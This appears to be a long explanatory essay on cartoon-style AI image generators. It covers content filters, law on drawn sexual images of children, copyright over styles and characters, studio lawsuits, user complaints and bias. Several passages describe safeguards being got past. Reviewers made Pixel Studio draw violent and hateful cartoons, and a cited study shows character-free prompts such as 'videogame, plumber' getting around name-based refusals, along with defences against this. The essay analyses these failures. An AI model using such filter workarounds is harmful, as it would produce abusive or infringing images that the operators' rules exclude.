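Google's Pixel Studio restricted style less than Meta's stickers did, but at its launch in August 2024 it blocked requests for images of people. A Digital Trends reviewer tried repeatedly to get around the block and failed, but easily generated images of SpongeBob SquarePants in a German uniform with a swastika, Elmo pointing a shotgun at Big Bird, and Mickey Mouse as a slave owner.

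The worst pictures showed well-known characters firing guns in a school, with dead students on the floor. Digital Trends chose not to publish them. 9to5Google's *Google's Pixel Studio image generation can easily go off the rails* describes one its writer saw, with dead children around the character holding the gun. If those children were human, the ban on depicting people had also failed, at least for background figures.

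Digital Trends tried many of the same requests in two of Google's other generators, Gemini and ImageFX, and both refused. ImageFX used the same large model as Pixel Studio, so the difference probably came from the filters around it, although Pixel Studio also ran a smaller model on the phone. Google told 9to5Google that all its image tools had similar rules on prohibited uses, but it evidently did not enforce them equally well.

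Google said it designed its tools to "respect the intent of user prompts", which meant that they might produce something offensive if a user asked for it. This is a reasonable defence of some of the pictures, since Digital Trends never got a gun or a drug without requesting one, and a history teacher might have a good use for a soldier in a German wartime uniform. It is a poor defence of the pictures of murdered schoolchildren, which Google's own rules presumably did not allow.

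Google also blocked individual requests. About a day after Digital Trends sent Google some examples, the app stopped making those pictures, but it still made pictures of school shootings. On the day the phones went on sale, Tom's Guide's *It’s shockingly easy to make offensive AI images with the Pixel 9* found that the app now rejected the word "swastika". The reviewer could still generate Bluey, the puppy from a children's television series, dressed as a German soldier of the Second World War. 9to5Google expected new offensive requests to keep getting through as Google blocked earlier ones.

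These were deliberate tests by journalists and people looking for something funny to post. They show that anyone could make such pictures, but not how often ordinary users did.

### Why children's characters make it worse

Google had reason to be wary of generating pictures of people, because earlier in 2024 it had switched off that feature in Gemini after the model depicted Nazis and America's Founding Fathers as Black. Refusing to draw people in Pixel Studio avoided another such dispute and kept the app from making fakes of real individuals. It did little to prevent violent or hateful images, because a cartoon sponge can also hold a rifle or wear a uniform, and the swastika or the dead students made an image offensive whoever else was in it. The ban may also have steered users towards famous characters as an obvious substitute for people.

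A famous character also makes the picture more offensive. An anonymous man in a Nazi uniform could be a textbook illustration, but a picture of Mickey Mouse as a slave owner isn't needed to explain slavery. Any humor in it depends on the contrast with a character people associate with small children. Tom's Guide remarked that neither Google nor the characters' owners would want anything to do with such pictures. The owners had the stronger complaint, since they had not built the app and depend on parents' trust.

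For cartoon characters, a drawn style may increase the risk of confusion. A competent cartoon of SpongeBob with a gun could pass for a still from his own programme, especially to a child, while a photorealistic version would look like someone else's joke. Meta's reason for leaving its stickers unmarked, that drawings are unlikely to be taken for real, therefore doesn't apply to characters who were drawn in the first place.

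### Apple's blocked words

Apple released Image Playground four months after Pixel Studio, with a much stricter filter. MacRumors thought Apple had learned from other companies' mistakes. The first version rejected "murder", "dead" and their synonyms, as well as the weapons and drugs already mentioned. It also rejected national flags and the names of countries such as Germany and Mexico, which MacRumors took as an attempt to prevent political images. The block on copyrighted characters would have stopped most of the images Digital Trends got from Pixel Studio.

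The app ignored some other words without notifying the user. This avoids an accusing message, but a user whose picture comes out wrong can't tell whether the app censored the request or misinterpreted it.

Some of the boundaries were odd, such as allowing "pistol" but blocking "shotgun". Apple may have wanted to allow glue guns and water pistols, but a character can also threaten someone with an ordinary pistol. The ban on country names was too broad, since it would block a farewell card for a friend moving to Mexico along with any insult to Mexicans. Word lists make both kinds of mistake because the same word can appear in harmless and vile scenes.

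It is unclear how much of this list remains in iOS 27. MacRumors has updated its guide for the new version, but the passage on blocked words still refers to the 2024 beta and mentions no new test. Apple has since replaced the app's model with one that runs on its servers (MacRumors, *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools*, 2026), and it may well have changed the filter at the same time.

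### American law on sexual drawings of children

Companies can choose how to handle cartoons of Nazis, but they have much less choice about sexual images of children, which can be criminal even as drawings.

American courts judge such images under two exceptions to free speech. One covers sexual images of real children, which governments may ban outright because making them involves abuse. The other covers obscenity. Under a 1973 test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

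In 1996 Congress tried to extend the ban on images of real children to any picture that appeared to show a child. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because the law covered pictures that involved no real child and did not have to be obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a new offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which relies on obscenity instead. It applies to "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and the child need not exist. According to the US Department of Justice, a first offender faces between five and 20 years in prison.

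In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld Seaton's conviction for receiving three sexual anime images of boys. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that a rough cartoon cannot be obscene when no child was involved and nobody could think otherwise. The 1973 obscenity test weakens their argument because it does not mention realism.

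The other appeal concerned AI-generated images. Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make photorealistic sexual images of children who did not exist, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. A district court dismissed the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

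The Seventh Circuit reasoned in three steps:

1. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home.
2. The Supreme Court later made an exception for images of real children, in order to protect those children, but Anderegg's images showed none.
3. The government argued that fake images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make real ones harder to prosecute. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002.

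The judges had misgivings about the result, and two of the three wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicts that the case will go there.

The two decisions are compatible, because Seaton was convicted of receiving images and the Anderegg ruling covers only keeping them at home. The ruling's reasoning would presumably also protect an obscene drawing kept at home. It does little to protect a company that runs an image generator, since the charges of producing and distributing still stand against Anderegg. The offence requires someone to act knowingly, so a company whose filter occasionally misses a picture is in a different position from a man who asked for it. A company that knew its app drew such pictures and did nothing would be harder to defend.

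### British law on sexual drawings of children

British law is stricter about possession. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009, in its chapter *Images of children*, makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, real or imaginary, with a maximum sentence of three years. The image must be pornographic, must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts, and must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

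Parliament added this offence to close a gap in an older law, which covered photographs and "pseudo-photographs" (images that appear to be photographs). *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* explains that most computer-generated pictures used to look too much like drawings to qualify. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. The answer affects the maximum sentence, which is five years for possessing an indecent photograph and ten for making one.

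But a drawn style does not always lead to the lesser charge. Hugh Nelson, from Bolton, took commissions from men who sent him ordinary photographs of children they knew, such as school portraits. He turned these into sexual images using 3D modelling software with an AI tool for transferring faces. Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, writes that the results looked like cartoons and would normally have counted as prohibited images. But the older law also treats an image derived from a photograph as a photograph. Police could trace 1,807 of his images to real photographs, and prosecutors charged him on that basis. Another 1,391 had no traceable source and remained in the lesser category.

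Rackham, who works for the police force that investigated Nelson, calls the outcome case law. Nelson pleaded guilty, though, so a higher court might still decide the point differently. Apps like Image Playground draw people from photographs in the user's library. If the approach stands, an indecent cartoon that such an app made from a picture of a real child could count in Britain as an indecent photograph of that child.

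The person who asked for it might also be a child. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* warns that children may face charges for uses of AI that Parliament did not have in mind when it wrote these laws. A filter that refuses the request therefore protects the 14-year-old who made it as well as the classmate in the photograph.

### What is left to the content filter

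A fixed drawn style leaves the filter with fewer subjects to screen. Pictures of burning buildings and cracked phone screens are risky mainly because someone might believe they are real, so an app that makes only cartoons can allow them. The filter still has to screen for subjects that do harm even when nobody believes the picture, such as hateful symbols, gore and sex.

An image generator can't block violent, hateful or sexual cartoons by checking the words in a prompt alone. Digital Trends got a picture of Paddington Bear on a crucifix, and neither "Paddington Bear" nor "crucifix" would belong on a list of banned words. A person or program also has to check the finished picture. A program used for this has to work on drawings, because one that learned to recognise nudity or wounds mostly from photographs may miss them in flat colours and thick outlines.

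Drawn styles can make it difficult to tell whether a figure is a child, because cartoonists often give adults large eyes, smooth faces and small bodies. Under the British offence, a figure counts as a child if that is the predominant impression the picture gives, even if some of the figure's features are adult. An app that allowed sexual cartoons of adults would have to make this judgement repeatedly, and some of its mistakes would produce images that are illegal to possess. It is much safer for a general-purpose phone app to refuse sexual pictures altogether.

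## Copyright in styles, characters and training images

Willison expected Apple's fixed menu of styles to avoid some of the plagiarism and copyright objections that other image generators had met. An illustrator may object that a generator imitates her style, a film studio that it draws the studio's characters, and a photographer that a developer trained it on his pictures. An app that makes only cartoons might satisfy one of them but not the others.

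### Why copyright does not protect a style

Copyright covers a particular work, such as a finished painting, but not the ideas and methods behind it. Anyone may paint a harbour at night in thick blue swirls, but they need permission to sell copies of another living painter's picture of that harbour. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, concepts and principles from protection.

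Copyright's exclusion of ideas extends to an artist's style as a separate element of a work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024). The report cites a federal court in California, which wrote that "style, no matter how creative, is an idea".

The boundaries of a style would also be hard to define. Suppose an illustrator is known for round-headed children, muted greens and loose ink lines. Other people use each of these features, and a court would have to decide how many a rival could combine. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, told the Copyright Office that a style is far too abstract to protect if people can identify it only by looking at several works together. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles. Google has a commercial interest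 in the answer, since it runs image generators.

The rule has limits, because a picture "in the style of" an artist can reproduce parts of her actual works, which may infringe her copyright. Benjamin Sobel, a legal scholar, argues that some of what people call style is sometimes copyrightable. An artist may also have a claim under trademark law if a seller leads buyers to believe that she made the pictures. Adobe has proposed a new federal right to sue people who intentionally imitate an artist's personal style with AI for commercial gain. The Copyright Office did not recommend protecting style under the new law it proposed on digital replicas, but it said it might reconsider if existing protections proved inadequate.

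### Why artists object anyway

A human imitator needs time and skill for each picture, but an image generator can produce hundreds in an afternoon for someone who cannot draw. An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023, the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style. The commenter described artists as "competing with a distorted version of themselves". A client who searches for an artist by name might find the imitation first, and the artist could lose a commission even if nobody has copied any of their pictures.

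A fixed menu deals with this complaint well, as long as the app ignores or refuses typed requests for other styles. Someone who asks for a dog in McKernan's style then gets a dog in the same Illustration style as everyone else. The developer also doesn't need a list of artists to block. Such a list would inevitably miss people, especially illustrators who are well known only in their own field, and users could get round it by describing a style without naming the artist.

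However, a menu does not address the more general worry that people will use their phones to make cartoons they would once have paid someone to draw.

### The Studio Ghibli pictures

ChatGPT had no such menu when it gained a new image generator in March 2025. According to OpenAI, the model could make photorealistic pictures and transform pictures that users uploaded. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* describes how users quickly began turning their photographs into scenes that looked like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one of these images as his profile picture on X.

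OpenAI said in its documentation for the new generator that it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, and eWeek notes that it had said the same in 2023 in the documentation for an older model, DALL-E 3. But OpenAI explained that the rule covered individuals and that "we do permit broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. In The Decoder's tests, some requests for Ghibli pictures produced a copyright warning and others produced the picture. The site suspected that the warnings were an unintended quirk of the language model.

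The distinction between an artist and a studio has some merit, because many people create a studio's style over many years and an imitation is less likely to take away one person's livelihood. But the distinction works poorly for Studio Ghibli, whose look is closely associated with one of its founders, Hayao Miyazaki. eWeek describes him as vocally opposed to AI. A user whose request for Miyazaki's style is refused can type "Studio Ghibli" and get much the same picture.

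The Ghibli pictures were all drawings, so a ban on photorealism alone would have allowed every one of them. A closed menu of styles without Ghibli would have stopped them. The closed menu therefore protects artists, and requiring a cartoon look adds nothing. Apple gave up this protection in stages, first by adding ChatGPT's styles and later by letting users type their own.

### Why cartoons may increase the risk with characters

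Copyright does protect characters. American courts protect comic-book characters, and others that are "sufficiently distinctive", independently of the films or comics in which they appear. A new picture of Mickey Mouse on a bus can therefore infringe Disney's copyright even if no Disney film contains that scene.

A cartoon-only generator is probably more exposed to this complaint than a photo-only one, though this is an inference. Many famous characters were originally animated, so a cartoon can come closer to the original than a photorealistic picture can, as with the Pixel Studio pictures of SpongeBob. The developer also has to train the model on cartoons, and many cartoons posted online show famous characters. The hashtags that Meta's team used to find sticker-like images probably brought in a lot of fan art.

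Drawn styles may also make accidental copies of existing characters more likely. A photographic generator asked for a mouse will probably produce a realistic animal, but a cartoon generator may well draw one that stands on two legs and wears clothes. That drawing could resemble Mickey Mouse, who will have appeared in the training images far more often than any other mouse of this kind.

Drawn-style and photographic generators differ only in degree in their risk of infringing copyright in characters. Chewbacca and Iron Man are best known from live-action films, so a photographic generator can copy them closely. A realistic picture of an animated character may also infringe, because copyright owners control adaptations of their work.

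### How easily generators draw famous characters

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily five image generators and one video generator produce protected characters. It used 50 popular characters from films, animation and video games, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario. Most of the analysis was done on Playground v2.5, an open image model.

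They used two measures. The first, DETECT, counts how many of the 50 characters appear recognisably in the pictures. The second, CONS, measures whether the pictures still show the general kind of thing that the user presumably wanted:

DETECT = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀

CONS = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₀) / 50

For each character, d is 1 if OpenAI's GPT-4V, used as the judge, recognises the character in the picture and 0 if it does not. The value c is the probability that another model gives to "yes" when shown the picture and asked a question such as "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" for Mickey Mouse.

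A company wants DETECT to be low and CONS to be high. A generator that refused every request would get a perfect DETECT score of 0, but it would be useless, and its CONS score would be low. If a user asks for Mickey Mouse and gets an unfamiliar cartoon mouse, d is 0 and c is close to 1, which is a reasonable compromise.

When He and colleagues prompted Playground v2.5 with only a character's name, it drew about 60% of the characters recognisably. When they instead used GPT-4 descriptions of about 60 words that did not name the character, it still drew about 48% of them.

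Much shorter prompts could also produce the characters. For example, "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. To find such prompts, the researchers searched the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images, for words that often appeared alongside each character's name. Five of these words worked almost as well as a full description, and 20 worked better. A user who wants an ordinary plumber for a homemade game could therefore get Nintendo's character without intending to copy anything.

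DALL-E 3, a commercial model, refused requests that named a character, but some descriptions got past the block. A filter that looks only for names therefore doesn't fully protect a company.

### Steering a generator away from a character

He and colleagues then tested ways to avoid generating the characters without refusing the request. One was prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's prompt with a longer one meant to avoid protected material. OpenAI used this method with DALL-E, and the researchers imitated it using GPT-4 and a copy of the instructions given to DALL-E's language model.

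The rewritten prompts could still identify a character. GPT-4 turned "Mario" into a description of a middle-aged man of Italian descent in a red shirt and blue overalls, with a bushy moustache and a red cap. Rewriting reduced the number of characters drawn from about 30 out of 50 to 14. The rewrites that failed to prevent a character from being drawn contained, on average, more of the words that identify the character than those that succeeded.

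The other method was a negative prompt, a second text that lists what the picture should not contain. As the generator removes noise, it moves the picture towards the main prompt and away from the negative one. To avoid Mario, for example, a developer could put "Mario" and "red hat" in the negative prompt. The results for Playground v2.5, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| Negative prompt | Characters drawn from the name (of 50) | Characters drawn after rewriting (of 50) | Consistency after rewriting |
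|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| The words "copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The general instruction to avoid copyrighted characters had no useful effect, perhaps because few captions in the training data use those words. Naming the character to avoid helped, and combining prompt rewriting with the longest negative prompt cut the number of copyrighted characters generated from about 30 to four. Consistency rose slightly, from 0.75 with the original prompts to 0.81, so users would still have got the kind of character they asked for, such as a plumber or a cartoon mouse.

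The combination also reduced the number of characters that the other open models produced. Stable Diffusion XL went from 33 to fewer than two, and the video generator went from 28 to 11.

However, a developer has to know which character to exclude before writing the negative prompt. He and colleagues assumed that the system could identify the character, which is easy if the user types "Mario" and harder if the user types "videogame, plumber". The AI judge was right only 82.5% of the time. A recognisable character is also not necessarily an infringing one, since courts decide that case by case.

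The study did not compare drawn pictures with photorealistic ones, so it cannot confirm that cartoons are riskier. Its models are also old, so its percentages should not be applied to current models. It does show that the main safeguards concern what the picture depicts.

Apple's filter was such a safeguard, since it blocked copyrighted characters and even a Mac mini. A list of forbidden names would not have caught the plumber, though. Users can also give the app a photograph as inspiration, so they could supply a picture of a character without typing its name. Apple's scans of finished images could catch both cases if they recognise characters.

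### The studios' lawsuits

On 11 June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the popular image generator Midjourney over its use of their characters, in the first such case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. One of their examples was the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court has since joined the two cases.

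Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* explains that the studios also allege that Midjourney can produce their characters from very simple prompts that name no character. This is unproven, but if true, it would mean that the problem with the plumber also occurs in a leading commercial product.

Earlier copyright suits against AI developers mostly concerned training data. The studios also complained about training, but they focused on the pictures that users could make, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out. This makes their cases especially relevant to a cartoon app, because anyone can compare its pictures with the originals.

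The studios argue that Midjourney infringes their copyright directly, by making and displaying the pictures, and indirectly, through its users. Indirect liability can be contributory, when a company encourages or helps others to infringe, or vicarious, when a company profits from infringement it could have stopped.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the contributory infringement claim (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). It relied on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limits internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They added that Midjourney's motion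 did not address vicarious infringement (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026).

The judge had not decided the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). A win for Midjourney would remove the contributory infringement claim but not the direct infringement claim.

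Another case has gone slightly further. In May 2026 a judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss the same three studios' suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the studios had made plausible claims of direct and indirect infringement.

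MiniMax argued that the studios did not plausibly own copyrights in the characters separately from the films. The judge disagreed, because the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters distinctive enough to qualify. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge also thought that sample pictures generated by the studios' lawyers made it plausible that Hailuo readily produced infringing images on request. The studios said the pictures often included costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt had not mentioned, which suggests that these details came from the model's training.

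MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and allegedly promoted it with pictures of the studios' superheroes. The judge considered this advertising enough to support the contributory claim, because MiniMax had actively encouraged infringement. The company also kept offering the service after the studios demanded by letter that it stop.

The MiniMax decision did not decide whether the pictures infringe, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the studios would have a valid case if their allegations were true. Some courts have reached a judgment, however. He and colleagues mention at least one lawsuit over generated characters that had already led to damages when they wrote.

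These cases give little support to a company that relies on a style restriction to avoid copyright liability. The MiniMax ruling did not depend on whether the pictures looked drawn or photographic. Apple's blocking of characters, rather than its cartoon style, would probably put it in a stronger position than MiniMax on the contributory claim.

### What a cartoon app may have learned from

A generated drawing provides little evidence of which images the model was trained on. Suppose two apps can draw the same hippo sticker, but one developer licensed every training image and the other collected them from the web without permission. Users could not tell from the sticker which app used licensed images, and an illustrator could not tell whether either developer had used her hippo drawings.

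A photographer can have a complaint against an app that never makes photographs, because the complaint can be about the images used to train its model. Evox Productions, a car photography company, has sued Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt for allegedly using at least 100,000 copyrighted car photographs to train image generators without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If another developer used one of those models to sell a sticker app that only made cartoons, Evox's complaint about the original copying would not change.

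Complaints about outputs and complaints about training can also have different outcomes. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* observes that even if courts allow developers to train on copyrighted works, recognisable pictures of characters could still create separate liability. A developer who blocks every character may still be liable for copying the films to train the model.

### Whether limits on output can excuse training

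A style restriction might still affect the legal argument about training. American developers usually defend training as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work. The purpose factor favours "transformative" uses, which have a new purpose and do not simply replace the original.

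The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report from May 2025, argues that limits on a model's output can make its training more transformative. For example, a model that reliably rejects requests for excerpts of copyrighted works is less able to serve the purpose of the works it learned from. The report is advice that courts are free to reject, and its argument covers limits on output in general without mentioning a ban on photorealism.

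This reasoning would help the developer of a cartoon app more against photographers than against illustrators. A car maker that needs a photograph for its brochure cannot get one from an app that only draws, so the app does not replace Evox's work. But an app trained on cartoons to make cartoons serves much the same purpose as its training material. The Copyright Office calls training "at best, modestly transformative" when a developer uses a particular type of work to make content for the same audience. If a model is trained further on a popular animated series to generate that series' characters, the Office finds it hard to see the use as transformative at all, unless the aim is to parody or comment on the series.

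The effect on the market supports the same conclusion. The Copyright Office argues that AI can harm authors by flooding a market with similar works, even if no single work is a copy. It gives the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels, which would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones the model learned from. It also says that imitating an artist's style can harm the artist's market, and suggests that the Ghibli pictures could make it harder for the studio to sell licences. So a style could matter in deciding whether the training was lawful, even though copyright does not protect it.

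A cartoon app would put the market for illustration at risk. If iPhone owners make their own birthday cartoons, some illustrators may sell fewer cards. A photographic generator would compete with photographers, and also with illustrators if it offered drawn styles. A style restriction therefore seems likely to move the legal risk from one group of artists to another, although no court has to accept this reasoning.

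The argument about flooded markets is also disputed. Quoting an appeals court decision, Meta told the Copyright Office that fair use does not punish a copier merely for entering the market for the same type of work. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* notes that the theory appears in neither controlling case law nor the Copyright Act. The Copyright Office itself acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

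### What Apple has said about its sources

Apple's three styles led Willison to guess that the company might have used only ethically licensed images. His reasoning works best for the last stage of training, since Meta's design experts needed only a few thousand stickers to teach a house style, and a large company could easily commission that many drawings. But Meta's model had already been trained on millions of images before that stage, and offering fewer styles does not reduce the number of images needed for that earlier training.

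Licensing images on a large scale is possible, though. Getty Images told the Copyright Office that fully licensed AI products were already on the market, and Shutterstock reportedly earned $104 million in one year from licensing material for AI. Apple could have afforded to license images for a photorealistic model as well as a cartoon one, so the cartoon styles are weak evidence either way.

When Apple introduced its photorealistic image model in 2026, it said the training data for its whole family of models included publicly available information, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data. It also said that it did not train on users' private data and that it respected web publishers' right to opt out.

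If this description also applies to the image model, Willison's guess would be wrong for the current version of the app. The description came two years after the original model, so it does not establish what Apple used in 2024. A publicly available picture may still be under copyright.

The opt-out may not help every artist, because web publishers control it and an illustrator's work often appears on the website of a client, a gallery or a magazine. The illustrator would have to persuade each of them to opt out. Apple also does not say whether it removes pictures it collected before a publisher opted out.

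A lawsuit can force a company to reveal much more. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over its training data to Disney and the other studios, according to PayAuthors. Midjourney must find everywhere it stores the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, then copy them all, with their captions, into online storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that nothing is missing. Only the studios' side will see the data, so an illustrator who suspects that her drawings are in it would probably have to sue as well.

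## What users lose and gain

People who complained about Image Playground before iOS 27 had three problems. Some wanted a photorealistic picture, which Apple's own model would not make. Some were content with a drawing but got a poor one. Others asked for a subject that the content filter refused. Only the lack of photorealistic pictures follows directly from the style restriction, since Apple could have improved the drawings or loosened the filter without allowing other styles.

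### Photographs the app would not make

In *Image playground and photorealistic images*, a post on Apple's developer forum from the iOS 27 test period, a developer wanted users to upload a photo of an object and get back a more polished version of the same photo. Before iOS 27, Image Playground returned an illustration. Someone selling a second-hand camera can't do much with an illustration, because buyers want to see the actual camera. Neither a better prompt nor a model that drew better cartoons would have solved this problem.

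Users also lose photographic mock-ups. A drawing can show where an oak worktop would go in a new kitchen, but not how the oak would look beside green tiles.

Some of these lost uses are close to the misuse that the restriction prevents. A generator that can improve the lighting in a seller's photo of a camera can also remove a scratch from the camera, and Apple could not easily have allowed the first edit without allowing the second. Shoppers who allegedly faked damaged goods to get refunds needed much the same ability.

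The closest measure of demand comes from Arena, a website that ranks image models by users' votes. It sorted more than 4 million of its users' prompts into seven categories, and "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery" was the largest, at about 43%. The categories overlap, so a prompt for a realistic portrait could count in two of them.

That figure probably overstates demand among iPhone owners. People who visit a site to compare image models are likely to be enthusiasts, and one sample prompt, for a picture of a misty Danish village, specifies a particular Nikon camera and the shutter speed. The category also includes pictures that look like film or television. Even if the share among ordinary users were half as large, Apple's model could not have fulfilled about one request in five.

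The three drawn styles on Apple's original menu would not have satisfied everyone else either. Arena's other categories include logos, traditional art techniques and anime, and the menu offered none of these as a style.

### A narrow choice of drawn styles

Some complaints about Apple's app were about how few styles it offered, which is a separate limit from the ban on photorealism. A company can ban photorealism and still offer 30 drawn styles.

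In June 2024, having seen only demonstrations of Apple's image app, Axios found the pictures cloying and childish. It predicted that adults would tire of them quickly and that older children would think them uncool. It also argued that the app, though meant to make messages personal, would make everyone's look alike. It thought adding more styles would not help, because the new ones would "all be edgier in the same way".

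The last point seems too strong. Two people choosing from 30 styles are less likely to send similar pictures than two choosing from three, even if neither invents a style. Axios is more persuasive about taste, because a user who dislikes Apple's idea of a cartoon can't avoid it by writing a better prompt.

Stephen Hackett wrote on 512 Pixels that he was glad Apple's tools did not make lifelike images, but that he was not much impressed with the results. He found Genmoji more fun and wished that Apple's image app would make pictures in the same style. Apple could have satisfied him by adding one more drawn style, without allowing photorealistic images.

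The ChatGPT styles in iOS 26 added anime, oil painting and watercolour, and an "Any Style" option could also produce realistic pictures. But users with a free ChatGPT account could probably make only one or two images before reaching a limit, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Brings Major Improvements to Image Playground*. Users now lost less from the restriction on Apple's own model because they could get a single realistic picture in the same app, though anyone who needed 20 had to pay or go elsewhere.

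### Drawings that missed the request

Many users who wanted a cartoon were disappointed with the one they got. A writer for Tom's Guide tried to decorate a Thanksgiving menu with a picture of the whole family, but couldn't find a way to put several people in one image. When the writer supplied a photograph of two family members, the app drew only one of them. It also replaced a greying beard with half a goatee.

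A reviewer quoted on the app's App Store page, Apple's *Bring Your Ideas to Life*, had similar trouble with the early version. Every person faced forward and appeared only from the shoulders up, so the app could not show a whole body or two people doing something together. Toback (2025), in *Image Playground*, a post on a Duke University site, complained that he could not paste in a prompt and that the app limited how much he could type. He thought it was more like a children's game than an image generator, and could not tell what it was for.

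Expressions were another weak point. In *It's Good for Apple, and Okay for You*, Pike (2024) reacted to his own portrait with "Hmm" and wanted to send a picture of himself making that face instead of the usual emoji. Apple added a menu of expressions in iOS 26, including one for thinking.

Cartoonists routinely draw families, full-length figures and puzzled faces, so these faults are not inherent in drawing. The restriction may have contributed indirectly, because training a model hard on a house style can make it follow prompts less well, as it did in some versions of Meta's sticker model. Apple has not published comparable measurements, so outsiders can't tell how many of the bad drawings resulted from style training and how many from using a model small enough to run on a phone.

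Apple may also have chosen the head-and-shoulders framing because it leaves little room for nudity or violence. If so, users lost full-length pictures because of a content restriction.

### Subjects the filter refused

The app would not draw a Mac mini, either with Sparks's friend or by itself, and he asked Apple to "at least let it draw your own products". The App Store reviewer who wanted full-length figures also asked for a fight between an eel and a tiger. The app did not recognise the words, and the reviewer called it "overly sanitized". Yet when Six Colors (2024) tried the app, it produced plenty of starship captains with laser guns. These boundaries must have seemed arbitrary to the users.

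The drawn styles could have allowed Apple a looser content filter, but the early app strictly limited both style and content. Some of users' frustration with "cartoons" was probably about the filter, and reviewers who call the app "limited" often don't distinguish between the two limits.

### How well the portraits served the people shown

Portraits were the app's main attraction, but they did not serve everyone equally well. iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* (2025) describes the best-known test, by the machine learning scientist Jochem Gietema. He gave the app a photograph of his own face and tested whether a series of prompts would change his skin tone. In some of the pictures, his skin was significantly darker and his hair was quite different, even though the photograph showed both.

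If a prompt about a job or hobby changes someone's skin colour in the picture, the model has probably learned to associate that job or hobby with a skin colour, and the user gets a stereotype instead of a portrait. But Gietema tested only one face, and pictures from the same prompt vary. To separate bias from chance, someone would have to make many pictures for each prompt, using photographs of many people, and measure the skin tone in each picture.

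According to iDownloadBlog, Apple limited faces to cartoon styles to minimise bias. Gietema's results suggest that this did not work well. A flat style could even make a wrong colour more noticeable, since an illustration may show a whole face in only one or two colours.

Photorealistic generators are also biased. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) made 3,200 photorealistic images with a Google model and an OpenAI model, using four prompts he intended to be neutral. The people in the images were far from evenly distributed by gender or by skin tone, which he measured on several standard scales. Unlike Gietema's test, his gave the models no photograph to follow, so the two tests don't show which kind of generator is more biased. They do suggest that adding a photographic style would not remove the bias by itself.

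Apple gave users some control over how a generic person looked. Six Colors describes a screen where users could choose among younger and older women and men of various racial groups. In Genmoji, users could pick a skin tone. These choices keep the model from using a default person, but they don't help users whose own photographs produce a poor likeness.

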